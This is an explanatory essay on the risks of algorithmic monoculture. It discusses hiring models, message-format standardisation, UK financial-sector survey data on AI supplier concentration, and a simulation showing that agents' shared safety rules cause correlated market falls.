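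The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the staff. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own staff. The firm would prefer the algorithm if it were perfect, so at some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent. At that accuracy, it does equally well using the algorithm or its staff against a rival that uses the algorithm. By the second condition, it would do better if both firms used their staff. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate leads both firms to choose it and leaves both worse off, even without an outage, attack or other unexpected shock.

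The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are mostly small. Total value falls by about 4 per cent in one case with two firms, and in another with three, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The loss disappears in one common model of ranking errors, and in some cases with many candidates a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the staff, both firms gain from using it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. It leaves open how large the loss can be in other models of monoculture.

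### Too little standardisation, or too much

The choice of a message format raises a similar problem. In a 1986 paper on standardization and variety, the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled users who prefer different technologies but also benefit from using the same one as others. When such users choose separately, they can standardise too little or too much, and the buying group could face either problem.

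Suppose each of five companies gains 1,000 dollars a year for every other company that uses its format, and another 4,000 if it uses the format it prefers. Two companies prefer format X and three prefer Y. If each uses its preferred format, the gains add up to 28,000 dollars. If all five use Y, they add up to 32,000. But the two that prefer X would each lose 1,000 by switching, so they stay with X unless the others compensate them. The other three would gain 2,000 each, which is enough to cover those losses.

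For the opposite case, suppose all five already use X. One company gains an extra 10,000 dollars from X, while the other four would each gain an extra 3,000 from Y. The total benefit is 30,000 dollars with everyone on X and 34,000 if the four move to Y together. But a company that moved alone would lose 4,000 dollars in benefits from its partners and gain only 3,000, so no company moves first.

Translators don't necessarily solve this problem. Farrell and Saloner (1992) found in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* that converters can make the market outcome worse. This could happen in the group if each company valued its preferred format at only 2,000 dollars. Without a translator, the two companies that prefer X would gain by joining the others on Y, for a total of 26,000 dollars. With a free translator that preserved half the benefit of a shared format, they would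 do better to stay with X, and the total would be only 24,000 dollars. Cheap translation by language models could have the same effect, because it reduces the pressure to agree on a format.

Farrell and Saloner also found that the only supplier of a technology may have an incentive to make conversion costly. The buying group might therefore have to pay extra for a translator to a dominant supplier's format, or do without one.

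*Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017) suggests that having several incompatible standards is valuable if users want different things. It is more likely to be wasteful if they want much the same thing, gain a lot from sharing a standard and would find it expensive to become compatible later. Companies that exchange invoices probably fit the second description when they choose a format. The same doesn't apply to their choice of model, since a shared format lets them use different models.

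### The case for monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. The paper mostly discusses an extreme form of algorithmic hiring, in which every firm uses the same ranking and no person reviews it. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 hiring model.

The most common objection is that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the number of algorithms. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten won't get one, whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Someone who comes second at one firm may be the best candidate left when the next firm hires.

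Critics also worry that one biased algorithm could exclude a whole social group, which seems less likely with 90 different algorithms. But a group can miss out without being at the bottom of every list, because a candidate who comes second in all 90 rankings can still get no job. Hedden and Raghavan concede that a single algorithm is riskier if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group. If none is, a mixture could still exclude a whole group, while a single algorithm could not. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect when it comes from one algorithm.

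Different algorithms can also exclude the same people year after year, which is another version of the objection to a shared one. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its first choice. A and C get jobs. If both rankings are reversed the next year, B is left out again. Hedden and Raghavan also reject the argument that fairness requires giving everyone some chance of a job, because candidates differ in merit.

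The reply about a fixed number of jobs is convincing for hiring, but it doesn't apply to many tasks that agents do. The five companies have no fixed number of suppliers to approve, and if all their agents wrongly flag an honest supplier as a fraud, it can lose all five customers. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture would probably exclude more people where places are unlimited. Their example is film awards, which could all go to the same actor, though they expect competition between award shows to limit this.

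Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether monoculture gives people too little control over their results, or too much. A rejected applicant can't try a different algorithm at the next firm, but a good algorithm would respond to new qualifications. Using many algorithms also favours people with the time and money to apply everywhere. But a single algorithm is an obvious target for anyone who wants a high score without deserving it. Hedden and Raghavan suggest averaging the scores of several algorithms, because a trick that works on only one would raise the average less. They conclude that these considerations don't generally favour either one algorithm or many.

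Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. In a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, firms with independent, equally accurate algorithms become almost certain to hire only the best candidates as the number of firms grows. The result holds only if the algorithms rarely make very large errors. Hedden and Raghavan object that real algorithms make correlated errors, and that firms can profit by finding good candidates the shared algorithm misses. They cite a result that, when firms can choose their algorithms, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. They call such losses modest because the gap is usually much smaller, although losing half the value would be serious.

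Their strongest reply is to combine the different algorithms into an ensemble that everyone uses. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble hired the best people, firms with separate algorithms came close behind, and firms that shared an ordinary algorithm did worst.

Hedden and Raghavan think the failure to explore is perhaps the most compelling objection. Suppose the buying group is choosing between two delivery firms, and the better one happens to be late at first. If all five companies share their records and choose the firm with the better average, they may never use the better firm again. With separate records, some of them would probably keep using it and learn that it is better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate records identify the better option more often. But they reply that real platforms try uncertain options on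 purpose, and that users' different tastes also cause some exploration. In a simulation of repeated hiring, separate algorithms again beat an ordinary shared one, but an ensemble chose better candidates than either.

An ensemble still needs most of the diversity that its supporters hope to do without. Somebody has to build or rent each of its members, which Hedden and Raghavan admit may be impractical. Every user also depends on the software that combines the members, so an outage there would stop all users. Hedden and Raghavan give good reason to doubt that monoculture generally makes hiring unfair, but they don't assess objections based on outages or attacks, so their paper provides little evidence about common-cause failures.

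### Concentration in British finance

Finance has some of the best data on how many organisations depend on the same AI suppliers. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey British financial firms every two years. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms listed their three main providers of cloud computing, models and data. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), gives the next survey's results for 196 firms.

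| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI uses that outside suppliers provide | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Share of the three largest model providers | 18% | 44% | 54% |
| Share of the three largest cloud providers | somewhat above 73% | 73% | 79% |

The trend towards a few model providers seems clear, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The 2026 figure covers only providers that firms reach through a programming interface, and different firms answered each survey. The shares are also based on business relationships, not on how much firms use each provider. If every firm used the same three providers equally, their combined share would be 100 per cent, even though each firm could switch to another provider during an outage.

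In 2026 outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms rated most important. Although 80 per cent of firms used agents, only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10 per cent used or planned to use agents to make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Most firms therefore do not yet risk having five agents all pay the same bad invoice, but an outage at a large provider could still affect many firms at once.

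*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates that a firm with one agent would need 2,245 dollars of capital to cover recoverable financial losses at a 99 per cent confidence level. With 256 independent agents, it would need 153 dollars per agent, but if the agents shared a base model, it would need 782 dollars per agent. Sharing a base model would therefore add about 161,000 dollars to the capital required for the whole fleet. If capital costs the firm 10 per cent a year, independence would save about 16,000 dollars a year, which is the most the firm should pay for it on these grounds. The real saving would be smaller, because agents with different base models still make some of the same mistakes.

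### Different models, or different rules?

Agents can also act together because they follow the same rules, even if they run different models. Kohli (2026) simulated AI agents that manage money for many clients in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*. In the main version, agents manage 5 per cent of the stock market. Each agent uses one of a few AI models to form opinions about 20 large American companies. Many agents also follow automatic safety rules, such as selling shares when prices become too volatile or a client's losses reach 15 per cent.

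Kohli measured how far the agents' own trades pushed the market down over five days in a one-in-100 case, then tested ways to reduce the fall.

| Change | Effect on the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model providers | +0.2%, indistinguishable from zero |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Limiting the agents' total trading on busy days | −35% |
| Giving clients' safety rules different settings | −52% |
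| The three changes to trading and rules together | −63% |

Using more providers made no measurable difference, because an agent's opinions mostly led it to sell one share and buy another. The whole market fell when the safety rules made many agents sell at once. The three changes together had no measurable cost for clients, and they reduced the fall by 59 to 70 per cent under 14 alternative assumptions.

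Diversity among providers helped when one of them went wrong. Kohli gave all the agents that used one provider a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05 per cent when that provider served 80 per cent of agents, 0.67 per cent when it served 40 per cent, and 0.19 per cent when it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider had the same false information, the number of providers made almost no difference.

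The simulated agents follow fixed formulas and aren't language models. Their opinions normally cause only small changes to a client's usual mix of investments. If real models often advised millions of clients to leave the stock market altogether, the choice of provider might matter much more. The paper is a single-author preprint with no data from real AI-managed funds. Still, the basic mechanism is plausible and applies outside finance. If the buying group's five agents all cancel orders when a price rises by 10 per cent, running them on five different models won't stop them from cancelling together. Giving them different limits between 8 and 12 per cent would at least spread the cancellations out, at very little cost.

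### What regulators and buyers ask for

British regulators are watching supplier concentration, but their recent published discussions do not set a minimum number of model suppliers. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that most participating firms saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules and preferred the existing approach, which sets broad principles and lets firms decide how to meet them. The participants have an interest in avoiding stricter rules, though they would also have to apply them.

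According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members discussed how little control firms have over suppliers' updates, which often arrive at short notice. They also noted that failures could be correlated even where the underlying models differ. A rule that only required firms to use two models would not prevent all of these failures.

Stricter rules may follow. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, signalled in June that increasingly capable agents would need their own rules. She doubted that people could realistically approve everything agents do. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) describes a paper by the trade association techUK on how more competition between AI and cloud suppliers could help financial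 firms grow. Hedden and Raghavan mention a much stricter 2022 proposal by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman to make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending.

For now, buyers mostly seek protection through contracts. Lewis Silkin lists provisions covering rights to audit suppliers, information about models' behavior and limits, procedures for incidents and model updates, and liability for losses. Such contracts can give a firm time to test an update or compensate it for a failure, but they don't keep its agents running during an outage.

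A plan for switching to another supplier could do that, and it may cost less than running two models all the time. But only a minority of firms in the 2026 survey had tested such plans, even though many depended on cloud suppliers they considered critical and hard to replace. In the yearly payment example, a backup that takes a week to connect is no use on the day of the deadline. The buying group would have to pay for a translator in advance and practise the switch. Its members could split that cost by how much each would lose if the payments failed.
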